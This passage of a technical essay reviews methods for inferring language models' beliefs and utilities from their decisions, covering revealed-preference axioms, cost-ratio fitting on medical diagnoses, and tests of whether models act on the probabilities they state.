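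The second absurd pair uses the same device as Yamin and colleagues' utility function that rewards a model for whatever it did. The first three steps are a proof, provided the programming language is reasonable. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much people disagree about what is rational. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The Allais pattern could come from the planner, if the person is misjudging probabilities, or from the reward function, if the person dreads the regret of having turned down a guaranteed million.

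Choices in games can also be interpreted as either preferences or mistakes. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews an experiment in which about 70 per cent of people with $10 gave something to a person with $5. When they could also take a dollar from the other person, the most common choice was to give nothing. Capraro and colleagues treat such effects as evidence of moral preferences, but an observer who cared only about the payoffs might call them mistakes.

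Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair", and conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that can't be inferred from behaviour. Machine learning researchers usually assume that the agent is rational apart from random noise, but this gives wrong results when the agent's errors are systematic. Other work they cite assumes particular biases, such as excessive impatience, and infers their strength together with the agent's preferences. A more flexible approach starts from a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to the agent's behaviour. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions, which researchers could try to identify.

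The result is less damaging to methods that assume little about the planner. To infer a belief from a matching probability, the experimenter still has to assume that the agent wants the prize, prefers a higher chance of it to a lower one, and treats events like known chances. The first two assumptions rule out the mirror-image agent, and neither requires the agent to maximise expected utility.

The reasoning that language models write before answering is another source of data. A model that calculates two expected values and picks the larger gives some evidence about its planner. But the reasoning may not match the choice. When *Sparks of Rationality* offered Qwen3-8B either $20 or $30, the model wrote in its reasoning that "Indifferent" was probably correct because it couldn't actually choose, but then answered $30.

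An experimenter can also assign the model a goal, such as maximising money, and study the errors it makes. Because the reward function is known, the experimenter can infer the planner from these errors, then use it to interpret choices where the model's utilities are unknown. This works only if the model makes the same errors when pursuing its own preferences as when following an instruction.

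## Estimating beliefs and utilities from the same decisions

Most of the methods so far measure either a belief or a utility, and hold the other fixed or cancel it out. An experimenter can also collect decisions that depend on both and look for one belief and one utility function that explain them all. Economists can test from choices alone whether such a pair exists. Researchers studying language models have instead taken the model's stated probability as its belief and estimated its utilities from its decisions.

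### Buying tickets on the weather

Suppose an agent can spend a budget on two kinds of ticket. A rain ticket pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and a dry ticket pays 1 if it doesn't. The experimenter sets the prices, records what the agent buys, and repeats this with new prices:

| Round | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Budget | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 6 rain, 2 dry |
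| 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 rain, 3 dry |

These purchases satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, because the first basket would have cost 10 in the second round, more than the budget. So some utility function over baskets explains both purchases. But if the agent maximises expected utility and doesn't like risk for its own sake, no single belief about rain explains them.

Write *p* for the agent's belief in rain and *u*′(*x*) for the utility of a little more money when the agent already gets *x*. In the best basket, the last unit of money spent on rain tickets adds as much expected utility as the last unit spent on dry tickets. In the first round, this means that

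*p* × *u*′(6)/2 = (1 − *p*) × *u*′(2)/1, so *p*/(1 − *p*) = 2 × *u*′(2)/*u*′(6).

A risk-averse agent has a *concave* utility function, meaning that extra money never adds more utility to a large payoff than to a small one. So *u*′(2) is at least as large as *u*′(6), the odds of rain are at least 2 to 1, and the agent's belief in rain is at least two thirds. In the second round, the same reasoning gives

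*p*/(1 − *p*) = ½ × *u*′(3)/*u*′(2),

which is at most one half, so the agent's belief in rain is at most one third. The agent bought more of the expensive ticket both times, which would make sense only if it had changed its mind about the weather.

The contradiction in this example doesn't depend on risk aversion. In the first round, the agent could have bought 2 rain tickets and 6 dry ones for 10 instead of 14. If it thought rain no more likely than dry weather, this swap would have given it at least as good a chance of the larger payoff for less money. So it must think rain more likely. In the second round, 3 rain tickets and 2 dry ones would have cost 7 instead of 8, so it must think dry weather more likely. Larry Epstein published this argument in 2000, and *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) explains that it applies to any agent that cares only about the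 probability of each payoff and prefers better chances of larger ones. This includes agents that seek risk and many that distort probabilities.

### The condition for any number of purchases

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, give a condition that covers any finite number of states and purchases. Their *Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility* applies to every list of pairs of payoffs that meets three requirements:

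- In each pair, the payoff on the left is larger than the payoff on the right.
- Each state appears on the left as often as on the right.
- Each purchase appears on the left as often as on the right.

For each pair, we divide the price of the left-hand payoff by the price of the right-hand one. The axiom holds if the product of these ratios never exceeds 1.

In the example, we can pair the 6 for rain with the 2 for dry weather in round 1, and the 3 for dry weather with the 2 for rain in round 2. Rain, dry weather and the two rounds each appear once on the left and once on the right. Both price ratios are 2, so their product is 4 and the axiom fails.

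The requirements cancel the quantities that the experimenter can't observe. In the best basket, the belief in a state multiplied by *u*′ of the payoff there equals the ticket's price multiplied by λ, where λ is the value of an extra unit of budget in that round. When we multiply the ratios for a balanced list, each belief and each λ appears equally often in the numerator and the denominator, which leaves only the prices and the values of *u*′. Because *u* is concave, the product of the *u*′ ratios can't exceed 1.

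Echenique and Saito prove that the axiom holds exactly when one belief, with a positive probability for every state, and one increasing, concave utility function fit all the purchases. Unlike Savage's theorem, this one applies to a finite record of choices. A computer can check it efficiently because taking logarithms turns the equation for each payoff into

log(belief) + log *u*′ = log(price) + log λ,

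and the search for a solution becomes a linear program. As in the kidney test, a choice shows only the sum of a belief term and a utility term. But here the same belief term appears in every round, and *u*′ must fall or stay level as the payoff rises, so a set of purchases can contradict the model even though a single purchase can't.

The axiom also assumes that money is equally useful in every state. If we allow utility to vary with the state, the condition becomes weaker, because each pair must then compare payoffs within a single state. The choices in the example fail even this weaker condition, because the agent bought more rain tickets when they were expensive and more dry tickets when those were expensive. But suppose that in round 1 it had a budget of 16 and bought 6 rain tickets and 4 dry ones. No single belief would fit its choices if money were equally useful in both states. But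 a state-dependent utility would fit if the agent badly needed the first 3.5 units of money in dry weather and cared much less about any more.

### Andrews's score

A pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish small contradictions from serious ones, so Andrews proposes a penalty. He multiplies the left-hand payoff in each pair by a factor *e* between 0 and 1 before checking whether it is larger. Lowering *e* eliminates comparisons between similar payoffs. If *E* is the largest factor at which the purchases pass, the penalty is 1 − *E*. In the example, the contradiction remains while 3*e* is greater than 2, so *E* is two thirds and the penalty is one third.

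The penalty is zero exactly when the axiom holds. When all the payoffs are positive, the penalty changes continuously with the purchases. Suppose the agent bought 6 rain and 4 dry tickets in round 1, then 2.6 rain and 2.7 dry tickets in round 2. It would still have bought slightly more of the expensive ticket in round 2, but the penalty would be only about 0.04.

Andrews contrasts this with an index that Echenique and others published in 2023, which measures how much the agent's belief would have to change between purchases. In the original example, odds of 2 to 1 in the first round and 1 to 2 in the second would explain both purchases, and each differs from even odds by a factor of two. Their index is easier to interpret, but it depends only on the order of the payoffs, so it doesn't improve as a lopsided purchase becomes more balanced.

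To test a language model, an experimenter could assign it a role, describe the states, and ask it to divide a budget at various prices. Andrews wrote in August 2026 that tests of this kind on language models "appear not to exist". Echenique, Imai and Saito ran similar tests on people in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*. Most people's choices were consistent with maximising some utility function. They responded to price changes in the direction that expected utility predicts, but too weakly to fit the theory. A model of ambiguity aversion in which the agent considers several probabilities and assumes the worst did not explain their choices any better.

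A language model could pass by always spending half its budget on each ticket, whatever the tickets are about. An agent with logarithmic utility and a belief of 0.5 would do the same, so the model would get a perfect score. Its purchases would fit a belief of 0.5 both for rain in the Sahara and for rain in Bergen. The experimenter would therefore need to vary the event as well as the prices, and check that the model's purchases changed with the event.

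### What a passing score leaves open

Now suppose the agent buys 2 rain tickets and 5 dry ones at prices of 2 and 1, then 6 rain tickets and 3 dry ones at prices of 1 and 2. These purchases pass the test, but they fit any belief in rain from one third to two thirds. Two agents at the ends of this range would be:

| Belief in rain | Utility of an extra unit of money |
|---|---|
| One third | Constant up to 2.5, then a quarter as much |
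| Two thirds | Constant up to 5.5, then a quarter as much |

Each agent would be willing to make both purchases. One thinks rain is unlikely and has little use for money beyond 2.5, while the other thinks rain is likely and values additional money up to almost 6.

More rounds would narrow the range. If the prices of the two tickets add up to 1, a risk-averse agent that buys more rain tickets than dry ones must assign rain a probability at least as high as the rain ticket's price. So if the agent still bought more rain tickets than dry ones when rain tickets cost 0.45 and dry ones cost 0.55, the lower limit would rise from one third to 0.45.

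The experimenter can also measure the utility function separately by selling tickets on a fair coin. With a budget of 9 and prices of 2 and 1, the agent with a belief of one third would buy 2.5 of the expensive tickets and 4 of the cheap ones, while the agent with a belief of two thirds would buy 1.75 and 5.5. Echenique and Saito extend their theorem to such mixtures of known and unknown probabilities. Like matching probabilities, the coin method assumes that the agent accepts the stated chance and treats bets on the coin like bets on the weather.

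Two purchases also can't reveal ambiguity aversion. Echenique and Saito show that, with two states and two purchases, any data that fit a risk-averse agent who assumes the worst of several probabilities also fit a risk-averse agent with a single belief. More purchases can distinguish these agents.

The test assumes risk aversion, so an agent that likes risk, as some language models seem to, can fail it despite maximising expected utility. Echenique describes a method by Polisson and colleagues that doesn't need this assumption. It checks whether suitable utilities exist for zero and the payoffs the agent chose, which Polisson and colleagues prove is enough. When the probabilities are known, this means solving a manageable set of linear inequalities. When the agent's beliefs are also unknown, the inequalities contain products of beliefs and utilities, and there is no known efficient algorithm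 for solving them.

A stated probability would narrow down the possible beliefs and utilities much faster, if the experimenter could trust it. In the example that passes, if the model's stated probability of rain were 80 per cent, its purchases could not be those of a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser acting on that probability. If the stated probability were 50 per cent, the purchases would be consistent with it but would not confirm it.

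### Inferring costs from diagnoses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used stated probabilities in this way. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, counting the two GPT-5 settings as separate models. The models diagnosed structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart and diabetes cases came from public patient datasets, and the childhood cases came from probability networks that clinicians specified.

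For each case, the researchers described the patient in words and asked the model for the probability of the condition. In a separate session, they asked the model whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. They counted "No" to the first question as deferring, so the model had three possible actions: diagnosing the condition, ruling it out or deferring.

Write *M* and *F* for the costs of a miss and a false alarm, as in the kidney test, and *D* for the cost of deferring. If the stated probability is *p*, the expected losses are:

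- (1 − *p*) × *F* for diagnosing the condition
- *p* × *M* for ruling it out
- *D* for deferring

For example, if *F* is 1, *M* is 4 and *D* is 0.5, an agent that minimises expected loss rules the condition out when its probability is below 12.5 per cent, diagnoses it above 50 per cent and defers in between.

To allow for noise, the researchers used the softmax formula, treating each expected loss as a negative utility. For a patient with a stated probability of 0.3, the expected losses are 0.7 for diagnosing the condition, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. With a noise parameter of 1, the predicted rates of these choices are about 35, 21 and 43 per cent. If the model deferred, the likelihood of these costs for that patient is 0.43. The likelihood for the whole dataset is the product over all the patients, and a computer searches for the costs that maximise it.

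Scaling the costs and the noise together changes nothing, as in the kidney test, so the search can determine only the ratios *M*/*F* and *D*/*F*. The researchers therefore set the noise to 1, and larger fitted costs then mean that the model chooses more decisively. With costs of 10, 40 and 5, for example, the model should defer on the same patient in about 88 per cent of runs.

The ratios are accurate only if the stated probabilities match the ones the model acts on. Suppose a model always states half the odds it acts on, so it says 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) when it acts as if the risk were one in three (odds of 1 to 2). Leaving aside noise and deferrals, doubling *M*/*F* would explain all its decisions perfectly. The experimenter would conclude that the model gave twice as much weight to missing the disease as it really did.

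### Fitted and self-reported costs

The researchers then checked how often the fitted costs, combined with the stated probabilities, gave the same action as the model's actual decision. They did the same with costs that the models reported themselves, once for the condition in general and once for each patient. They also repeated the decisions with the model's own stated probability added to the prompt and fitted new costs to those:

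| Model | Self-reported, general | Self-reported, per patient | Fitted | Fitted, own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The self-reported costs generally described the decisions poorly. All the models tended to report a higher cost for misses, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied. GPT-5, in both settings, also tended to overstate the relative cost of deferring. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models often cannot accurately state the costs that their decisions reflect.

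The general prompt said that the model was helping to design a clinical decision support system, and asked what it thought the relative costs "should be". The question about each patient used the same words. Both therefore asked for a recommendation. A doctor could sincerely recommend one set of costs and act on another, so the mismatch shows only that the models don't follow the costs they recommend. It doesn't show whether they know which costs they do follow, which a prompt could ask directly.

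The match rates for fitted costs also need a baseline. A model that deferred on every patient would match perfectly with a deferral cost of zero, whatever probabilities it stated. The researchers report that some models did almost always defer under the basic prompt. On diabetes, the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs in 98.6 per cent of cases and its self-reported costs in none. This would happen if it deferred on nearly every patient but recommended a substantial cost for deferring. Comparing each match rate with the frequency of the model's most common action would show how much the probabilities and costs improve on that baseline.

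The last column of the table is more impressive, because GPT-5 with high reasoning made decisions that matched its fitted costs in every case when its own probability was in context. Under the basic prompt, its decisions matched in only about three quarters of cases, so something other than that probability must have affected them.

### Errors in the stated probabilities

Yamin and colleagues tested whether errors in the stated probabilities could have distorted the fitted costs. When they added random noise that changed each probability by about 10 per cent of its value on average, the median cost ratios for the basic prompt moved by no more than 2.5 per cent. Replacing each stated probability with the average of five separate answers moved the ratios by less than 2 per cent.

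They also asked for probabilities with a prompt that specified the costs of each error. This changed the models' answers more than repeating the question did, especially for Llama and DeepSeek-R1. They then used each set of probabilities in turn to estimate the cost ratios for decisions made under stated costs. The median difference in *M*/*F* was 0.59 for Llama but between 0.12 and 0.20 for the other models.

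These checks are good evidence that random errors in the stated probabilities did little harm, but they are weaker evidence about consistent errors. If a model always halves its odds, averaging five answers will not correct the bias, and noise scattered evenly around each answer will not reproduce it. Detecting a consistent error requires decisions in which the costs are known or cancel out.

### Telling a model which costs to use

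The researchers next gave the models specific costs for each kind of error and for deferring, then estimated the cost ratios again from the new decisions. They measured how far each ratio moved towards the specified one on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a model's *M*/*F* was 2 under the basic prompt and the specified costs had a ratio of 8, a new estimate of 4 would be halfway there.

The ratios usually moved towards the target, but often by too little or too much, and in a minority of cases they moved away from it. The relative disutility of a miss moved the wrong way more often than that of deferring. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to get close to the target (80 to 120 per cent of the way). GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to move towards the target but stop short, Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move in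 the wrong direction.

A clinic would care more about whether the instruction reduced harm. To predict this, the researchers calculated what each model should decide given its stated probabilities and original fitted costs. They then repeated the calculation with the same probabilities but the requested costs. The predicted benefit is the percentage reduction in loss, measured with the requested costs and the patients' true conditions.

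Take four patients and a clinic that considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, and ignore deferrals. The last three columns show what a model would decide if it treated a miss as one, four or two times as bad:

| Stated probability | True condition | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Healthy | No | No | No |
| 30% | Ill | No | Yes | No |
| 40% | Healthy | No | Yes | Yes |
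| 60% | Ill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total loss to the clinic | | 4 | 1 | 5 |

If the model moves from a ratio of 1 to the clinic's ratio of 4, the loss falls by 75 per cent. If it moves only to 2, it still misses the second patient and adds a false alarm for the third, so the loss is 25 per cent higher than at a ratio of 1.

The predicted and actual reductions correlated at 0.56 across the combinations of model, condition and requested costs. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used the costs they had fitted to the new decisions instead of the ones they had requested. They infer that the first predictions were inaccurate mainly because the models only partly adopted the requested costs.

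That reading seems reasonable, but the two correlations are different kinds of evidence. The 0.56 comes from predictions that use no information about how the models responded to the instruction. For the 0.91, the costs were fitted to the same decisions whose results they were then used to predict. It shows that the stated probabilities and a new set of costs can summarise the models' behaviour after the instruction, but not that anyone could have forecast it.

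### Telling a model the probability

If belief and utility are separate parts of the model, correcting its belief should not change its costs. The researchers tested this by adding to the basic prompt a reference probability calculated from the patient data or the clinicians' networks. They predicted the benefit by replacing the model's stated probability with the reference and keeping its original fitted costs.

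This time the predictions failed. Their correlation with the actual benefits was −0.26, so the instruction tended to help slightly less where the theory predicted a larger benefit. After the researchers fitted new costs to the decisions made with the reference probability, the correlation rose to 0.75. The models had become more decisive, as if deferring had become worse relative to making a mistake. So supplying a probability seems to have changed the implied costs as well as the belief.

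New information about the patient can't fully explain the change, because giving a model its own stated probability from another session also shifted the implied costs and made the model more decisive. If the model had already been acting on that probability, seeing it should have made no difference.

One possible explanation is that the fitted penalty for deferring reflects partly the model's preferences and partly how much it could learn from another test. The analysis assumes that the penalty is the same for every patient, but a doctor orders more tests partly because the results might change the diagnosis. A model that is unsure whether the risk is 10 or 50 per cent has more to gain from another test than one that has just read that the risk "has been estimated to be" 30 per cent. Reading the estimate could therefore make a model more decisive without changing how much it cares about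 misses, false alarms or the trouble of testing.

The sample answers in the prompts may also have contributed to the shift. As printed in the paper, the basic prompt ends with a sample answer in which the model cannot decide, while in the sample answers for the prompts with a probability or stated costs, it can. A model that imitated the sample would defer less often when the prompt included a probability, whatever the number was. Using the same sample answer in every prompt would show how much of the shift remains.

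Whatever the cause, this result is a problem for experiments that estimate a model's cost ratio by telling it the risk. They assume that the model weighs a miss against a false alarm the same way whether it is given a probability or has to judge one from a patient's record. The evidence against this assumption is strongest for the cost of deferring, so the assumption might still hold for the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The existing answers could help settle this, because the prompts also asked the models what they would decide if they had to choose. Fitting *M*/*F* to those forced answers alone, with and without a supplied probability, would show whether the probability changed how the models weighed the two errors or only how willing they were to give a diagnosis.

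## Testing whether one belief explains many decisions

The cost ratios that Yamin and colleagues fitted to medical decisions are right only if the models acted on the probabilities they stated. In an earlier paper, *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026, also titled *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*), Yamin, Tang and colleagues derived two patterns that a model's decisions must show if its stated probability is its belief. The patterns hold whatever the model's utilities are, so stated probabilities can be checked without knowing the costs. They see this as a way to apply Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of "use", which requires a model to rely on a belief when it produces its output.

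### A near-rational agent

A strict expected-utility maximiser with a clear preference would give the same answer every time it saw the same patient. Language models don't, so the paper allows for noise. Write *p* for the agent's belief that the patient is ill, *V*ₐ(*p*) for the expected utility of action *a*, and *q*ₐ for the chance that the agent takes that action. A near-rational agent sets these chances to maximise

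Σ *q*ₐ × *V*ₐ(*p*) − *C*(*q*),

where *C* acts as a penalty on being too decisive. It has to be strictly convex, meaning that a compromise between two sets of chances always costs less than the average of their penalties. If *C*(*q*) is *s* × Σ *q*ₐ × log *q*ₐ, the solution is the softmax formula with noise *s*. Other penalties produce other kinds of noise, and the tests work for all of them.

Two restrictions make the definition testable. Utility depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, and the penalty is the same for every patient. The patient's record can therefore affect the decision only through the belief.

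### The action should add no information

Take all the patients to whom such an agent gives the same belief. Its chance of ordering a test is the same for each of them, so it tests the ill ones no more often than the healthy ones. In symbols,

Pr(*a* | *p*, ill) = Pr(*a* | *p*, healthy) = *q*ₐ(*p*).

Yamin and colleagues call a stated probability *sufficient* for a decision if, once we know that probability, the action gives no further information about who is ill. An agent can meet this condition with inaccurate beliefs. It could put the risk at 80 per cent for patients of whom only 10 per cent are ill, as long as its decisions depended only on that belief. An agent that weights probabilities can also meet the condition, because the distorted probability depends only on the original one.

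Suppose a model states a risk of 20 per cent for each of 100 patients, and 20 of them are ill. It orders a test for 50 patients, of whom 15 are ill, and declines to test the other 50, of whom 5 are ill. An agent that believed the risk was 20 per cent for every patient might test half of them because its choices were noisy, but it could not favour the ill ones. The model must have responded to something in the patients' records that its stated probability left out.

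The model may not have been hiding anything. The same figures would arise if it believed the probability was 10 per cent for half of these patients and 30 per cent for the other half, tested those above 20 per cent, and imprecisely reported 20 per cent for all of them. Random noise in the decisions does not make a model fail this test, but random noise in the stated probabilities can. Asking repeatedly and averaging the answers can reduce that noise. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* averages five answers from a separate prompt that mentions no actions or payoffs.

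A model can also fail the test because its utilities vary from patient to patient. If it took more care with younger patients and misjudged how age affects the risk, its actions would correlate with illness even among patients about whom it held the same belief. A failure therefore shows that the model is not a near-rational agent holding the stated belief, but doesn't identify which part of that description is wrong.

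A model that wrote random numbers and made random decisions would pass this test, because its decisions would carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore need another one.

### Choices should move with the belief

With two possible conditions, the expected utility of an action is a straight line in the belief:

*V*ₐ(*p*) = *u*(*a*, healthy) + *p* × *d*ₐ, where *d*ₐ = *u*(*a*, ill) − *u*(*a*, healthy).

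Let *p*′ be a higher belief than *p*, and let *q*′ and *q* be the chances that the agent sets at each. Each set is the best one for its own belief, so the agent can't gain by swapping them:

Σ *q*ₐ × *V*ₐ(*p*) − *C*(*q*) ≥ Σ *q*′ₐ × *V*ₐ(*p*) − *C*(*q*′)

Σ *q*′ₐ × *V*ₐ(*p*′) − *C*(*q*′) ≥ Σ *q*ₐ × *V*ₐ(*p*′) − *C*(*q*)

When we add the two lines, the penalties cancel, and what remains is

(*p*′ − *p*) × Σ (*q*′ₐ − *q*ₐ) × *d*ₐ ≥ 0.

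So the sum of *q*ₐ × *d*ₐ cannot fall as the belief rises. If the only actions are "test" and "no test", this means the agent orders tests at least as often for patients it considers more likely to be ill.

With three actions, the test has to combine how often each is chosen. In the earlier notation, where *M* is the penalty for a miss and *F* is the penalty for a false alarm, *d* is *F* for diagnosing the condition, −*M* for ruling it out and 0 for deferring. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these values become 0 for ruling out, 1 for diagnosing and *M*/(*M* + *F*) for deferring. For *M* = 4 and *F* = 1, the share of diagnoses plus 0.8 times the share of deferrals should rise with the belief.

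The experimenter doesn't know *M* or *F*, so Yamin and colleagues search for the weights that give the model the best score. They sort the patients into fifths by stated probability and use a linear program to find the weights that make the smallest rise in the sum from one fifth to the next as large as possible, leaving out steps where the model's choices don't change. This smallest rise is the model's score. A negative score means that the sum falls at some step whatever the weights.

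### Why no further test is possible

Yamin and colleagues prove that such data can test nothing beyond these two conditions. If a model's stated probabilities, actions and patient outcomes satisfy both, some utility function and some penalty *C* describe a near-rational agent that believes the stated probabilities and produces exactly the same data. The result allows *C* to have flat stretches, and it uses a more general version of monotonicity when there are more than two possible patient conditions. The proof uses a theorem by Rockafellar to show that choices that pass the monotonicity test are the slopes of a convex function, and it derives the penalty from that function.

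Yamin and colleagues compare passing these tests to failing to falsify the stated belief, not to proving it. With two possible conditions, both tests depend only on how the stated probabilities order the patients. A model that always states half the odds it acts on orders the patients the same way, so it does just as well. The tests can support the claim that a stated probability tracks the model's belief, but not that the two are equal.

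The tests also allow the model to have any preferences. Because the search can choose any weights, a model that ruled out heart disease more often as its stated probability of heart disease rose would pass the monotonicity test. The search would fit it as an agent that prefers wrong diagnoses, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image agent again. An experimenter can exclude this agent only by assuming that the model prefers correct diagnoses.

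### Four models and four medical conditions

The experiment used the same four conditions and four models as the later work on cost ratios. As in that work, the models gave probabilities and decisions in separate contexts. The experiment tested each of the 16 combinations of model and condition on 200 patients, five times per patient.

All 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test. The researchers estimated the *mutual information* between action and outcome given the stated probability, which is zero when the action adds no information about the outcome. The estimates ranged from 0.02 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes to 0.42 for Llama on colic, and every confidence interval lay above zero. The researchers did not report what the same procedure gives when the action adds no information. Shuffling the actions among patients with nearly equal stated probabilities would provide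 that baseline.

To see how much the failures matter, they trained a random forest, a standard prediction method that averages many decision trees, to predict which patients were ill. One version used the stated probability alone, and another also used the model's action. By this measure only eight of the 16 combinations improved by more than chance could explain. The table gives averages over the four conditions, along with the monotonicity scores and a comparison of prompts discussed below:

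| Model | Cut in prediction error from adding the action | Monotonicity score | Spread of repeated answers (points) | Difference under a scoring rule (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 | 9.7 | 21.8 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the failures are small for the strongest models, whose stated probabilities are imperfect but informative. The averages support this, but the results differ widely between conditions. On heart disease, adding the action reduced the error by 10 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Anyone planning to rely on stated probabilities for heart patients would need to check them on heart disease rather than trust the average.

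The researchers also recalibrated the stated probabilities to match how often patients were ill. All 16 combinations still failed, and 15 of the 16 estimates went up. They infer that poor calibration does not explain the failures. That is right, but the experiment was almost certain to give this result, because relabelling the probabilities does not affect the test as long as different probabilities stay different, and their recalibration method also merges neighbouring values, which loses information.

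On the monotonicity test, nine combinations scored clearly above zero. Six had scores compatible with zero, so the choices might not move with the stated probability at every step. Only Llama on fever clearly violated monotonicity, with a score of −0.011. Llama on colic had the highest score, 0.266, but also the largest mutual information. A model's choices can therefore rise steadily with its stated probability and still depend considerably on other things.

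None of the four diabetes scores was clearly positive, and deferral may partly explain this. If a model defers on nearly every patient, its choices barely change, so its actions carry almost no information and it comes close to passing the sufficiency test without using a belief. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the lowest mutual information of any combination. Its monotonicity score on diabetes was exactly zero, and adding the action made no improvement.

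### Scoring rules and probabilities that fit together

A belief should also stay the same when the model has a different reason for reporting it. Yamin and colleagues repeated the probability question with a warning that they would score the answer by its squared error, a strictly proper rule. They compared the resulting change with the spread of repeated answers to the same prompt (last two columns of the table). Two independent answers to one prompt would typically differ by about 1.4 times that spread, so there is no sign that the warning changed anything for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Llama's answers moved by about 22 percentage points, well beyond the variation between repeated answers.

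The answers may have been stable because the models already reported their beliefs, or because they ignored the scoring rule. Testing an improper rule would help to distinguish these explanations. The paper's appendix contains a prompt with such a rule, based on absolute error, but the results table covers only squared error.

The paper then checks the law of total probability, which Potash tested on newer models. The researchers withheld one fact about the patient, such as body weight, and compared the risk the model stated with the risk implied by its answers for each possible value of that fact. The models' answers were typically much less consistent than those of random forests trained on the true probabilities, and no model was best throughout.

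Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. An agent can act faithfully on its stated probability of 0.25 even if its other stated probabilities imply 0.18. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model acts on what it states should therefore compare its statements with its decisions, since a Dutch-book test provides little evidence about this.

### One hidden belief behind 16 answers

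Every test so far treats one stated probability as the candidate belief, so ordinary noise in that number counts against the model. Smolin and Wilder instead treat the belief as a hidden quantity that every answer measures with some error. A model might, for example, put an event at 60 per cent but turn down a bet on it at 2 to 1, which is worth taking at any probability above one third. Pal and colleagues found many contradictions of this sort in betting. Smolin and Wilder point out that people contradict themselves in similar ways, and we still find it useful to credit people with beliefs. They ask whether a single hidden number for each case can predict most of what the model does.

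Each model received 16 questions about every case. Three required an assessment: a numerical probability, a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 required a decision. One was plain ("Decide whether this patient should be screened"), and 12 used the matched probability thresholds, bets and cost ratios described earlier, with four values of each.

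The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each:

- *Kidney disease*: whether to screen a patient, given a profile from a US health survey.
- *Werewolf*: whether a player is secretly a werewolf, given what one other player could see in a game between language models. The plain decision was whether to eliminate that player in a final vote.
- *Survey experiments*: which of two versions of a social science survey would produce the higher average answer. In one case, people rated how well blue-collar workers were doing after reading about either a rising stock market or a mobile phone network. The plain decision was which version to test again.

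Write *z* for the hidden belief in a case, a number between 0 and 1. The chance that the model says yes to decision *j* is given by

log-odds of yes = αⱼ + βⱼ × log(*z*/(1 − *z*)), with βⱼ above zero.

This closely resembles the threshold rule for the kidney test, with αⱼ/βⱼ in place of log *r*, and βⱼ measures how decisively the model chooses. The fitted threshold for question *j* is −αⱼ/βⱼ, the log-odds of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no.

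The numerical probability follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with an average of *z*. A parameter, φ, sets its precision. With φ = 50, for instance, the stated probabilities for a belief of 0.25 would average 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The two questions with five options use a similar formula for ordered categories. All 16 answers are independent given *z*, so any correlation between them must come from *z*.

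Smolin and Wilder estimated these parameters separately for each model and domain, using 64 per cent of the cases for fitting and another 16 per cent to decide when to stop. On the remaining 20 per cent, they inferred *z* from some of the answers and predicted the others.

For example, suppose *z* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.25, β is 3 for every decision, and the model's fitted thresholds match the instructions. The model orders a test at a threshold of 10 per cent and declines one at 33.3 per cent. The probability of both answers is about 0.49 if *z* is 0.1 and 0.74 if *z* is 0.25, so by Bayes's rule the probability that *z* is 0.25 rises to 0.6. At a threshold of 20 per cent, the model would order the test with probability 0.70 if *z* is 0.25 and 0.08 if *z* is 0.1. The predicted probability that it orders the test is therefore 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.08, or about 45 per cent. The real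 calculation does the same for all values of *z* from 0 to 1.

### How well the hidden belief predicts

Smolin and Wilder predicted all 13 decisions from the three assessments, and then the assessments from the decisions. Their main measure is *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. They also report R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain.

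The most capable of the nine models had concordance between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60 and 90 per cent, and less capable models scored much lower. R² is calculated against a benchmark that already uses how often the model says yes to each question on the test cases, so the high figures can't come merely from predicting that models order more tests at a 5 per cent threshold than at 33.3 per cent.

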